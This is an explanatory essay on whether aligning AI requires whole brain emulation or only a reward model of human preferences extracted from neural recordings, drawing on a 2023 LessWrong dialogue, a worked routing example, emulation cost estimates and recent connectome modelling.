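# Does aligning AI need whole brain emulation, or only a model of human preferences drawn from brain data?

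## What is the claim that preferences are enough?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want. Part of the difficulty is that, before any engineering, somebody has to put what people want into a form a machine can use. People are bad at writing this down because they leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Most current methods avoid this problem by training systems on human judgements, such as which of two answers a reader prefers. A much smaller group of researchers and forum writers has looked to the brain. They reason that what a person wants must depend on something in that person's head, so perhaps one could copy it from there.

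Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, is the most literal way to do the copying. It uses a computer model that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes two ways to build such a model, neither of which anyone has carried out for a human. Engineers might measure how every neuron responds to its inputs and how the neurons connect, then run the resulting model without understanding it. Its source code would look like an enormous parts list. Or neuroscientists might first work out the brain's learning algorithms, write them as readable code, and fill in one person's beliefs and desires from a scan.

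Uploading appeals to people worried about AI because a copy of a decent person would presumably stay decent. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), an essay in defence of uploading, treats this as an existence proof that an agent can be more capable than a person and still share nearly all of that person's goals, since the copy could be run faster than the original.

The claim that preferences are enough starts from the idea that an upload contains far more than safety requires. An upload would reproduce the person's bad memory for names and fear of wasps as well as everything that matters. Preferences, in the sense used here, are what a person wants, represented as a ranking or score over outcomes. They are much smaller than a policy, which is the full rule for how an agent acts in every situation, including situations that never arise. A grandmaster and a beginner who both care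 only about winning at chess have the same preferences but very different policies.

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's policy, meaning how they choose actions. A less demanding proposal is to copy only their preferences into a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or outputs by how much the person would favour them. An optimiser, which need not resemble a brain, would then search for the actions that the reward model scores highest.

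### What the instruments measure

The preferences would have to come from neural recordings, which measure brain activity. The main kinds of recording differ considerably in what they detect. The figures below are rough.

| Recording | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (scalp electrodes) | Voltage on the scalp from large groups of neurons active together | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
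| MEG (magnetic sensors) | Weak magnetic fields from the same sort of currents | Several millimetres near the surface, worse for deep sources | Milliseconds |
| fMRI (blood-flow imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Two or three millimetres, deep structures included | One image every second or two; the blood response peaks about five seconds late |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltage inside the skull, on or in the brain tissue | Single neurons to small patches, only where surgeons put the electrodes | Under a millisecond |

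Researchers often combine brain-recording methods. Meta's *Building AI That Processes Language as People Do* (2022) describes a project that models fMRI and MEG data together, because MEG takes a snapshot every millisecond and together they can show where activity occurs and in what order. Any of these signals can also be a training target for a neural network. Negi (2025), for instance, adjusted all the weights of existing language models so that their internal representations would predict the blood-oxygen signal of people following a story. Implanted electrodes give the finest detail, but few people have them. The Transmitter's *AI model helps decode brain activity underlying conversation* describes one study as the first to record from such electrodes while people held natural conversations.

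Every instrument trades detail against coverage. Each fMRI measurement covers a cube of tissue containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Implanted electrodes can isolate single neurons, but only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion. None of these recordings can supply the detail an upload would need. It's less clear how much detail a model of preferences would need. A liking for honesty lasts for years, so millisecond timing may not matter much. The main question is whether a coarse signal contains any trace of that liking.

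### The exchange of November 2023

The direct argument over uploads and preferences grew out of a plan by David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad. He had studied biophysics at Harvard and led a project to record from the nervous system of a tiny worm. He later ran the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. In a 2023 workshop talk, *Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines*, Dalrymple proposed swelling preserved brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes could resolve the synapses, and tagging the receptor molecules there. Experiments on living brain slices and organoids (small lumps of lab-grown neural tissue) would show how to turn a static picture into a running brain.

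In early November a user of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, organised a written dialogue about this plan. The user, jacobjacob, invited davidad; Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation; and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) deals mostly with microscopes and proteins. The hope behind the plan was that uploaded alignment researchers could work much faster than biological ones, and that people would have better grounds to trust them than to trust a language model given the same job.

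Among the possible shortcuts Thiergart listed was having an AI system fill in the gaps between sparse tissue samples. Jacobjacob went further and suggested training a giant transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to predict neural activity the way a chatbot predicts the next word. This would avoid scanning tissue altogether. Jacobjacob called it "imitative neural learning" and wondered whether it might preserve alignment better.

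Thiergart's intuition was that a transformer trained only to reproduce brain signals would offer weaker grounds for trust than an emulation. An emulation shares the brain's structure as well as its behaviour, and the billions of living humans give some idea of how minds with that structure turn out. She suspected that networks about the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 could learn to reproduce the signals, and that the bottleneck was good recordings of the living brain. This made her more worried, because the resulting system might be powerful without being aligned. Training could produce a system that matched a human's inputs and outputs but worked differently inside, and it might behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. She added that this could happen without any intention to deceive.

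Another participant in the dialogue mostly agreed, and granted that brain signals reveal a little more than words do about the process that generates them. But they objected that a network trained on recordings can only extrapolate from examples, whereas a scan of the brain tissue would let researchers deduce what the brain will do. A different contributor said the main question was whether this would produce human-like systems or merely "humanish" ones.

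Thiergart does see a use for brain data. At the time, she and davidad had an open funding request for a related experiment. Their Manifund proposal, *Activation vector steering with BCI*, was to scan about 25 volunteers with fMRI and look for simple mappings between their brain states and the internal states of a language model, on a budget of about $244,000. One use they hoped for was reward models that reproduce humanlike brain states while evaluating something, which they thought might hold up better on unfamiliar cases. According to a later progress note on the same page, the project had not reached its minimum funding and had not started. Using brain data to improve a reward model is a more modest aim than trusting a network because it predicts a brain.

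By 3 November, a reader of the dialogue had posted a reply on LessWrong, framed as a question. The reader's main point was that Thiergart had set the target too high. The network need not approximate an entire brain, the reader argued, because only the preferences are needed from it. Extracting a reward model and optimising for it would give a similar result to an upload. The reader linked this to superimitation, Vanessa Kosoy's term for producing behaviour that pursues another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does.

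An earlier version of the idea appeared in a forum discussion of the alignment conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. One commenter asked whether people might understand the brain well enough to extract the part that assesses value and put it on a computer, but doubted that this would be a solution. The 2023 post went further by proposing a method and giving some reasons to think it might work.

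One reason was that networks had already reconstructed images and speech from MEG recordings, with a little success on speech even from EEG. Those results show that the recordings contain information a network can find, but they concern what a person is seeing or hearing, which is easier to decode than what a person wants. A picture on a screen activates a large, well-mapped part of the brain at a moment the experimenter chooses. A standing preference for honesty over comfort has no such moment, and may not show up in a recording unless something in the experiment engages it.

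The other reason was that deep learning keeps surprising people when it scales up. Few would have predicted GPT-4 from the description of a network trained to guess the next word, so training one to guess the next MEG reading might also yield more than expected. But this argument would support almost any large training run. The reader sketched a few designs based on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, but found too little public MEG data to train anything near that size. A common rule of thumb calls for about twenty training tokens (units of text, roughly word fragments) per parameter, or 140 billion here. If each millisecond snapshot counts as one token, that comes to about 39,000 hours in the scanner. Neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical, so the real requirement would probably be higher.

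The reader's reply reduces what has to be extracted. This is a real gain, because a person can look at a ranking of outcomes and object to it, which nobody can do with a list of synapses. But it doesn't resolve Thiergart's worry about what a network trained on brain signals does in situations unlike its training data. A reward model drawn from that network inherits the problem, and may assign strange scores in the same situations where the network would have made strange predictions.

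### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises.

1. Optimisers with equal preferences and equal capacity reach similar results over a long enough time, whatever they are made of.
2. Neural recordings carry enough information about a person's preferences.
3. Someone can extract a reward model from a network trained on those recordings.
4. An optimiser pointed at that reward model achieves what the person wants.

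The 2023 post states premise 1 outright. In its example, a neural network, an optimiser built by hand and one assembled by a freak accident of physics have identical preferences, so they should end up doing similar things. If that is right, copying how the brain pursues goals is wasted effort.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and one could be true without the other. The recordings might contain the information even if nobody knows how to extract it as a score. A network that predicts brain activity well contains whatever helps with prediction, in whatever arrangement training produced, and no component has to correspond to "how much this person would like that". There is little evidence on this. A reply under the 2023 post pointed to a project for training language models on fMRI data, and *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, apparently the write-up of that project, reports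 an inconclusive attempt to improve a model's moral reasoning this way.

There is also a more principled reason to doubt premise 3, or at least to doubt that the extracted model could stay small. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends a hypothesis it calls weak upload necessity, which says that, for a typical person, building a smarter agent aligned to her is very difficult in practice unless the agent is built, explicitly or implicitly, around an emulation of her. If an AI system consults a model of its user before every decision, that model must cover a huge variety of tasks, and each new kind of task draws on more of what she knows and cares about. The model therefore keeps growing until it is itself an upload of her.

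The essay concedes that some things can be left out, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing, and that neither side has an airtight mathematical argument. The disagreement is then about how much of a person affects what she would want in circumstances she has never met. A reward model could be tiny if it only had to rank her holiday plans, but it might need a good part of her ability to reflect if it had to evaluate institutions and technologies that don't yet exist.

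Premise 4 does not follow from the other three, though it appears to. Premise 1 applies only to optimisers with identical preferences, but a reward model extracted from recordings would only approximate the person's preferences. Premise 1 also assumes equal capacity, whereas the reason for using a powerful optimiser is that it can do more than the person can.

### Three algorithms, one scoring rule

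Premise 1 is simple enough to test on paper. For example, a courier has to drive from a depot to a clinic through a town with three junctions, A, B and C. All the roads are one-way. From the depot, the road to A takes 4 minutes and the road to B takes 7. From A, the road to B takes 2 minutes and the road to C, which passes a school, takes 3. From B, the road to C takes 4 minutes and the road straight to the clinic takes 9. From C, the road to the clinic takes 3 minutes.

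The courier wants to arrive quickly but strongly prefers to avoid the school. The scoring rule adds one point per minute and ten points for passing the school, and the lowest total is best. The courier has five possible routes.

| Route | Minutes | Passes the school | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, A, B, C, clinic | 13 | No | 13 |
| Depot, B, C, clinic | 14 | No | 14 |
| Depot, A, B, clinic | 15 | No | 15 |
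| Depot, B, clinic | 16 | No | 16 |
| Depot, A, C, clinic | 10 | Yes | 20 |

Three unrelated algorithms can apply the rule. An exhaustive search lists all five routes, adds up each total and picks the lowest, 13.

A backward search starts at the clinic and finds the lowest total from each junction to the clinic. From C, the total is 3 points. From B, going through C gives 4 + 3 = 7, which beats the direct road at 9. From A, going through B gives 2 + 7 = 9, which beats the school road at 3 + 10 + 3 = 16. From the depot, going through A gives 4 + 9 = 13, which beats going through B at 7 + 7 = 14. The backward search therefore picks the same route as the exhaustive search, but adds up only two of the five complete routes.

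A random search tosses a coin at each fork in the road, scores the resulting route and keeps the best one so far. Finding the best route takes three particular tosses, at the depot, at A and at B, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/8. The chance of missing it in all *n* attempts is (7/8)ⁿ, or about 26% for ten attempts and about 0.1% for fifty.

All three algorithms find the same route, and someone who saw only that route couldn't tell which algorithm had produced it. Premise 1 is right about this much. The example also shows why the proposal appeals to people. Suppose the courier has always driven through B straight to the clinic out of habit, for a penalty of 16 points. A perfect emulation of the courier would keep taking that route. Given the courier's own scoring rule, any of the three algorithms would find a route that scores three points better.

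The example also simplifies the problem by supplying the scoring rule. A researcher who only watched the courier would have to decide whether the courier took the 16-point route out of habit or because of something enjoyable along that road. A commenter on the 2023 post objected that humans may have no well-defined preferences to find.

Even with the rule supplied, the algorithms converge only on a score. If two optimisers each come within a small distance ε of the best possible score, their scores differ by at most ε, but their actions can differ in every respect that the score leaves out.

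This is clearest when two routes tie. If the road from the depot to B were one minute shorter, the route through B and C would also score 13. The exhaustive search would then return whichever of the two routes it listed first. The random search, if it replaces its current best route only with a strictly better one, would settle on the route through B and C two times in three, because that route needs only two lucky coin tosses. The difference matters only if the courier prefers one of the routes. Suppose the road from the depot to B runs under the bedroom window of a nurse who works nights. The courier would care about waking the nurse, but the scoring rule omits this, so list order or coin tosses would decide whether the courier takes that road. A reward model drawn from coarse brain recordings would probably omit a great deal, and plans for a company or a country would include an enormous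 number of near-ties.

Limiting each algorithm to four complete routes causes a different problem. An exhaustive search that starts with the routes that use the fewest roads would reach the best one last, so it stops too early and returns a route that scores 14. The random search has a 41% chance of finding the best route in four attempts. The backward search stays within the limit because it discards the worse roads at each junction and has only two complete routes left to compare when it reaches the depot.

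The words "equal capacity" in premise 1 are meant to deal with this, but their meaning is unclear. If capacity is the amount of computing allowed, these results show that the premise is false. If capacity is an optimiser's final score, the premise is true by definition and gives us no information about the world. The phrase "over a long enough time" is a better fix, and it works for five routes. But sixty forks in a row would create more than a billion billion routes, and an exhaustive search that checked a billion every second would need over 36 years. For problems of any practical size, the choice of optimiser affects the result, because every real search stops early and different methods stop in different places.

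A search can also do damage before it ends. The backward search works from a map. Suppose there is no map, and the random search has to learn about the roads by driving them. One attempt in four goes past the school, so fifty attempts mean twelve or thirteen drives past it before the search returns a route that avoids it. That route gets the same score as before, because the rule scores only the route returned. The rule could also score every drive made during the search. That would help after the first drive past the school, but a system with no information about where the school is can't avoid it the first time. Two optimisers with the same preferences can therefore do very different amounts of damage while reaching the same answer, depending on the information they start with.

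I would weaken premise 1 to the claim that very different optimisers do about equally well on the same score, given the same knowledge and enough search. This still supports the 2023 post's main point that an optimiser needn't work like a brain, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the score.

Suppose the extracted reward model gives a penalty of 2 points for passing the school, but the courier's own penalty is 10. The school route then scores 12, and all three algorithms choose it.

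Smaller errors can be harmless for a while. With a penalty of 6 points, the school route scores 16 and every algorithm still picks the right road, so testing the model on this town would reveal no error. Then the council opens a direct road from the depot to the clinic that takes 5 minutes and passes the school. By the courier's own preferences, the new road scores 15 and the old route is still better at 13. The faulty model scores the new road at 11, so the van starts taking it past the school.

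## What would whole brain emulation add, and what would it cost?

Suppose the courier's employer had an emulation of the courier instead of the faulty reward model. When the council opens the direct road past the school, someone could ask the emulation about it. The emulation might ask whether children are about at that hour, think it over, and explain its answer, whereas a reward model only returns a number. On many questions that a powerful AI system might face, people have no view until they have thought for a while, and an emulation copies that thinking too.

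The 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents fast uploaded researchers as a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive. A hundred copies of one good researcher, each running at ten times normal speed, would do a thousand years of work in a year. Uploads would also go wrong in familiar ways because, as one participant pointed out, people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise the signs of something seriously wrong with one.

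Davidad wrote in the comments that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. A scan records the state of the synapses, but nobody knows how to simulate the way they change. Commenters disagreed about how much this would matter. One imagined uploading a contestant on the way into the International Mathematical Olympiad and guessed that the copy would still do well. Another replied that the contestant had done most of the figuring-out in months of practice beforehand, and that a copy of the physicist Ed Witten that couldn't build on its own new results would write no groundbreaking papers. This is a large drawback for the research plan, but a smaller one for using an emulation as an adviser, because an emulation without memory could still judge a proposal in one sitting. It couldn't think a hard question over for a day or more, though, as people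 often do when deciding what they want.

Commenters also disagreed about what the extra time would achieve. One thought that ordinary researchers with a hundred years could solve alignment if anybody can. Another guessed that they would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and everyone would die when the hundred years ended. Davidad doubted that uploads would save the world even if they could learn, and said this was part of the reason he no longer works on them.

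### Deducing behaviour from the wiring

The dialogue's best argument against the shortcut is that a network trained on recordings can only extrapolate from them. How it extrapolates depends on its inductive biases, which are the kinds of pattern it tends to learn when several fit the data equally well. Structural data, by contrast, describe causes of everything the brain does, such as which neurons connect and which receptor proteins sit at each synapse. Someone who knew the whole structure and the rules governing each part could calculate the brain's response to a situation nobody has recorded. The participant who made this argument called this predicting "deductively rather than inductively", and claimed that the biases of any learned component would then have no impact.

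For example, a vending machine might refuse coins once its cash box holds 400. If the owner empties the box every night, a log of 10,000 sales may include no refusals, and a network fitted to the log would predict a normal sale for the 401st coin, even though the machine's circuit diagram shows the rule.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to define its subject. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. By this definition, a network trained on brain recordings is also a simulation,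 though its data is much richer than a diary. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) make a similar comparison between two ways of forecasting weather. A statistical model of the past few days and a physical model of air currents might make similar predictions, but they expect the physical model to generalise better. Their paper takes the feasibility of brain emulation as an axiom, so it doesn't help establish whether anyone can build one.

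The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, gives some idea of how much data the inductive route needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues, who trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57, so reaching 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. The limits of induction don't explain all of the error, because the networks had no data on what the worms were sensing, such as a smell they were reacting to.

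Deduction needs true premises, but a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs, the signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also release signalling molecules outside their synapses. Given a billion dollars, Davidad would have recruited a team to fill this gap by using machine learning to infer the equations that govern a living brain from static scans. The deduction would then depend on a learned component with inductive biases.

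A weaker version of the argument is still good. The learned component of an emulation models individual neurons rather than the whole person. When a person faces a moral dilemma that nobody has faced before, each neuron still receives pulses much like its usual ones, and researchers can test a neuron model on millions of those. A network trained on recordings of the whole person lacks this advantage, because the dilemma is new to it. The open question for emulation is whether small errors across 86 billion modeled neurons would cancel out or accumulate.

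### Six hundred thousand microscopes

The difficulty of emulation depends on what the scan has to capture. Davidad reasons that thought is too fast to be carried by slow chemical diffusion, which leaves synapses and the voltages across cell membranes. But membranes contain many kinds of protein that control how a neuron responds, and he bets that at least dozens of them matter. If so, the scan would have to capture the density of each kind throughout the brain as well as the wiring. He gave about a 70% chance that these proteins would be an obstacle.

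When asked for a rough calculation, he gave two estimates. Both start with 1,400 cm³ of brain and spinal cord, expanded elevenfold in each dimension, which multiplies the volume by 1,331 to about 1.9 m³. The tissue could be imaged with a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates and photographs one thin layer at a time, or with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays and feeds them to experimental stations called beamlines.

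| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron beamlines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one machine | 10,000 µm³ per second | 600 seconds per mm³ now, assumed to become 60 |
| Total machine time | About 6 million years | About 3,000 years |
| Machines needed to finish in ten years | About 600,000 | About 300 |
| Price of one machine | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The $120 billion covers only microscopes, not research, staff or tissue handling. Elsewhere, the dialogue mentions about $500 billion over fifteen years. The $120 billion estimate also appears to assume that one pass over the tissue is enough. Fluorescent tags come in a limited number of distinguishable colours, so identifying dozens of proteins may mean repeatedly washing out one set of tags and adding another. Ten rounds would take ten times the microscope time. Davidad also suggested joining several dyes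 into a single multicoloured tag, which would avoid the repeats if the chemistry works, though he said chemistry was his weakness.

The assumed speed, however, now looks too low. Ten thousand cubic micrometres of swollen tissue per second corresponds to only about 7.5 cubic micrometres of the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Tavakoli and colleagues have since imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, or about 43 per second, in enough detail to trace the neurons. At that rate the job would need about 100,000 microscopes, which would cost $21 billion at davidad's price. Mass production might lower that price. One participant calculated that if each doubling of output cuts the unit cost by a fifth, the last microscopes would cost 1.4% as much as the first. But that calculation starts from the first unit ever built, and light-sheet microscopes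 are already on sale, so the real saving would be smaller.

The $3 billion estimate is less reliable. It assumes a tenfold speed-up that nobody has achieved yet, and without it the cost rises to $30 billion. X-rays are also bad at telling protein tags apart, so the synchrotron would measure little besides shape. The estimate therefore holds only if synapse size and cell type are enough to predict which proteins are present. Testing this requires tagging the proteins in samples from every brain area, so the cheaper method still has to solve the hardest technical problem of the more expensive one, though on less tissue.

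Neither estimate covers turning the images into a map of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the full cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Davidad's $120 billion comes to $1.40 per neuron. At $100 each, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and more tangled than a larval zebrafish's. Most of the money has paid people to correct errors in automatic tracing. The newest software makes far fewer errors, so the price should keep falling, but it would have to fall much further to make mapping a human brain affordable.

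Running the emulation adds a hardware cost. A commenter on the dialogue estimated $30 billion for a single upload, but later acknowledged a tenfold error in one step, which lowers the estimate to $3 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 of the 288-gigabyte chips they use for comparison. A large company could afford this, but a hundred copies running at ten times normal speed would be much harder to afford. The memory estimate is also too low if the simplified neurons leave out something important.

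### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes supports the first step of davidad's plan, which is to get a human connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. He wants that map whatever comes afterwards, but he doubts that engineers could use it to build a working mind without understanding how the parts work. He gives his reasons in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*.

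For example, while an infant suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst puts a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which releases the milk. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, so for decades nobody could explain how they fired together. In 2008, a computer model reproduced the bursts by having the neurons release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs. The chemicals then spread through the surrounding tissue. A programmer who knew about the reflex could have left out this mechanism and written "release a pulse every few minutes during suckling". Someone building up from single neurons would have needed to include it, and without knowing about the reflex would have had no hint that anything was missing. The example also casts some doubt on davidad's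 argument that slow diffusion can be ignored.

Another example is the aversion people develop to food that made them ill. The aversion forms if the nausea comes a few hours after the meal, but not if it comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites a 2015 study that found a likely mechanism, in which a new taste sets off two chemical changes inside neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes later, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. If a laboratory characterised these neurons by what had happened to them in the last few seconds, its data would make no sense. An upload could manage without food aversions, but Byrnes suspects that something similar makes an idea easier to recall if you were thinking about it three hours ago, and an uploaded researcher would be worse off without that.

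His list also includes synapses in the thalamus that join three neurons instead of two, with one of them wired backwards, and receptors that can set off chains of reactions with almost any effect over almost any timescale. He adds that neurons store some information in the cell nucleus, and that support cells called astrocytes change their gene activity over the course of a day. He also points out that biologists have known the wiring of about thirty neurons in a crustacean's stomach for decades but still can't fully explain what the circuit does, and that no one has reproduced all of the worm's behaviour.

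Each of these details might not matter, but Byrnes argues that a team without understanding can't find out which ones do. If its simulation fails to match the brain, the team can't tell whether the cause is a missing receptor, a bad scan or a bug. To address this, Davidad proposes practising on organoids, which are small enough for researchers to record every neuron while the tissue is alive and then scan the same tissue. This would catch many errors. But an organoid doesn't release milk or remember a bad oyster, so a model could match its activity perfectly and still lack whatever those behaviours depend on.

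Byrnes thinks the best outcome for safety would be an unreadable file that runs one kind, clever person and breaks if anyone changes it. The kind of emulation he thinks could work, though he would like to be wrong, is emulation with understanding. It offers less protection because it produces readable learning algorithms, which people can edit. Someone could train a version with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace all the ordinary human drives with a single drive to raise a share price. The people running a secret project with good controls might resist making such changes, but if the method were published, others would try. He expects uploads to exist for a couple of years at most before other brain-like AI does.

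### Where emulation stands

No one has emulated any animal well enough to settle these arguments. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but recordings still cover only about half of its neurons at a time. The model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 includes 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

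The fruit fly has gone better. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons and fitted a single number, the strength of a synapse, which they applied to the whole brain. The result agreed with experiments on 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far for deducing behaviour from structure, since almost nothing in the model came from fitting it to behaviour. It covers circuits that biologists already knew well, however, and the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. It also omits most of the chemical signalling that Byrnes worries about. (Shiu is a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so its account of his model isn't independent.)

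The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, and by January 2025 people had checked some 1,700 of their axons, the long fibres that carry signals away. In a human sample of the same size, people have fully checked 104 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record all 70 million neurons of a mouse at once, so a mouse emulation would have to infer most of its activity from structure.

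In early March 2026, one of the founders of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its antennae and eats a banana. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, the chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. But the company's technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and credits the connectome and brain models that other groups had published.

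Critics asked how the brain was moving the body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and asks whether it showed the patch of activity that tracks which way a real fly is facing, a known marker of working memory. Two weeks after the announcement, a preprint made the problem vivid. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on the worm's connectome that can drive a digital fly's body. If a worm's wiring can walk a fly, then lifelike walking is very weak evidence that the wiring inside is a fly's. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

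The episode matters for alignment because anyone who relied on a human emulation would face the same question with much higher stakes. A copy could chat convincingly and still differ from the original in how it weighs other people's lives. Linssen and Koene of Carboncopies want standard tests of an emulation's abilities across many domains. Those would help, but they only sample behaviour, so judging an emulation would still require some of the generalising from observed to unobserved behaviour that the scan was supposed to make unnecessary.

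Eon's next goal is to simulate a complete mouse connectome, which it expects to do within two years, according to Wright in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* Whole-brain wiring maps grew from about 300 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every four years. At that rate, a mouse map would be finished in the 2060s and a human map early in the next century. This estimate rests on only two data points, and better software should speed up the work, but finishing the mouse in two years would take more than better software.

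AI has progressed much faster. The commenter who proposed the Olympiad test in November 2023 chose it because GPT-4 couldn't solve the problems. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. AI could speed up emulation too, and davidad thinks it has already sped up tracing neurons through images. But he expects manufacturing and repairing the microscopes, the main expense, to be the last part AI helps with. Unless AI development slows down a great deal, a human emulation will almost certainly come too late to guide the first very powerful systems. If those systems do most of the work of building the emulation, people will have to trust them before it exists.

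### If morality needs the whole brain

*Neuroscience and Alignment*, a forum essay, takes seriously the possibility that emulation is both out of reach and the only approach that would work. It starts from the observation that the human brain is the only working example of a system with human values. The hope is that those values, or whatever generates them, come from mechanisms that researchers can study separately from the rest of the brain.

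Suppose every computation in the brain contributes to human morality. According to the essay, training on human judgements, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would then fail too, because a model trained this way does less than a whole brain does and so must lack some computation that morality needs. Only emulations would be aligned in that case.

The argument shows that it is inconsistent, though common, to reject a reward model drawn from brain data because values are too entangled with everything else, while being relaxed about RLHF, which has even less access to the brain. It doesn't show that emulation is better than extracting preferences, because it doesn't establish whether values really are that entangled.

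The argument also has a gap, because even if a brain uses all of its parts to reach moral judgements, another system might not need to. The three algorithms that planned the courier's route did different computations and produced the same answer. Disgust probably affects what people condemn, and disgust involves smell, but a model could predict the condemnation without a sense of smell. A missing computation might also cause mistakes in only a few unusual cases. One commenter objected that morality could be simpler than a full mind, and the essay's author replied that the conclusion holds only in worlds where decoding values requires understanding the entire brain. That's fair, but even in those worlds the argument needs approximations to fail, and it gives no reason to think they would. It's a separate question whether small errors stay small when a powerful optimiser searches for them.

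Another commenter doubted that the brain is such a good example to copy, arguing that moral reasoning fits human life as a puddle fits its hole. The same decision-making algorithms may no longer fit in a brain 357 times larger. The author replied that most people would surely keep the drive not to kill their friends and family for something meaningless. Perhaps they would, but the objection also applies to uploads. It is weaker for a plain copy running at normal speed, whose life would stay roughly human, than for the most useful copies, which would be sped up a great deal or given extra neurons.

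## How would a reward model be built from brain recordings?

The 2023 post describes the procedure in a sentence or two. It proposes training a transformer on brain signals, extracting a reward model from it, and using an optimiser to maximise that reward. Standard machine-learning methods can fill in most of the missing steps. Suppose the courier agrees to be recorded in an MEG scanner so that the employer can derive the scoring rule from the recordings.

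### From the scanner to a score

Researchers would start by recording the courier's brain activity while the courier evaluates options. They might show two routes on a screen, with a note of what lies along each, and ask which one the courier would rather drive. They would keep the brain recordings, a log of what the screen showed, and the answers. This relies on the courier reacting to the word "school" in a scanner much as they would to seeing a real school while driving.

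Transformers take tokens as input, so researchers must first divide the brain signal into tokens, and any information they discard at this step can't be recovered later. Brain signals have no natural units like the words in text, and research groups divide them in different ways. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a project that trains large networks on EEG, a token is one second of signal from one electrode. For electrodes inside the brain, *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* describes one network that treats all the neurons in a time step as a single token, another that splits them into groups, and a third that uses one token per spike.

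The network then learns either to predict the next token from the earlier ones, as a chatbot does, or to reconstruct tokens that the researchers have hidden. Neither task requires labels, so the network can train on any recording. But most of what the scanner picks up from the courier will come from seeing, reading, moving and getting drowsy. If the courier's liking for a route accounted for 1% of the variation in the signal, a network that left it out would predict almost as well as one that included it.

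A reward model has to output scores. Even a perfect predictor of the courier's brain activity wouldn't do that, because it would take in brain activity and output only more brain activity. An optimiser also needs scores for outcomes that nobody has experienced yet, and there are no recordings of those.

One way around this is to give the network the stimulus as well as the signal. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a network on recordings from mice watching films, and it can predict how neurons in the visual cortex will respond to a given video. A human version might take a description of a route and predict the courier's brain response to it. The mouse results suggest that this prediction would be rough. Given the video and the preceding second of neural activity, the best networks made predictions that had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual responses,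 where 1 would be perfect. Some of the shortfall is noise that no network could predict.

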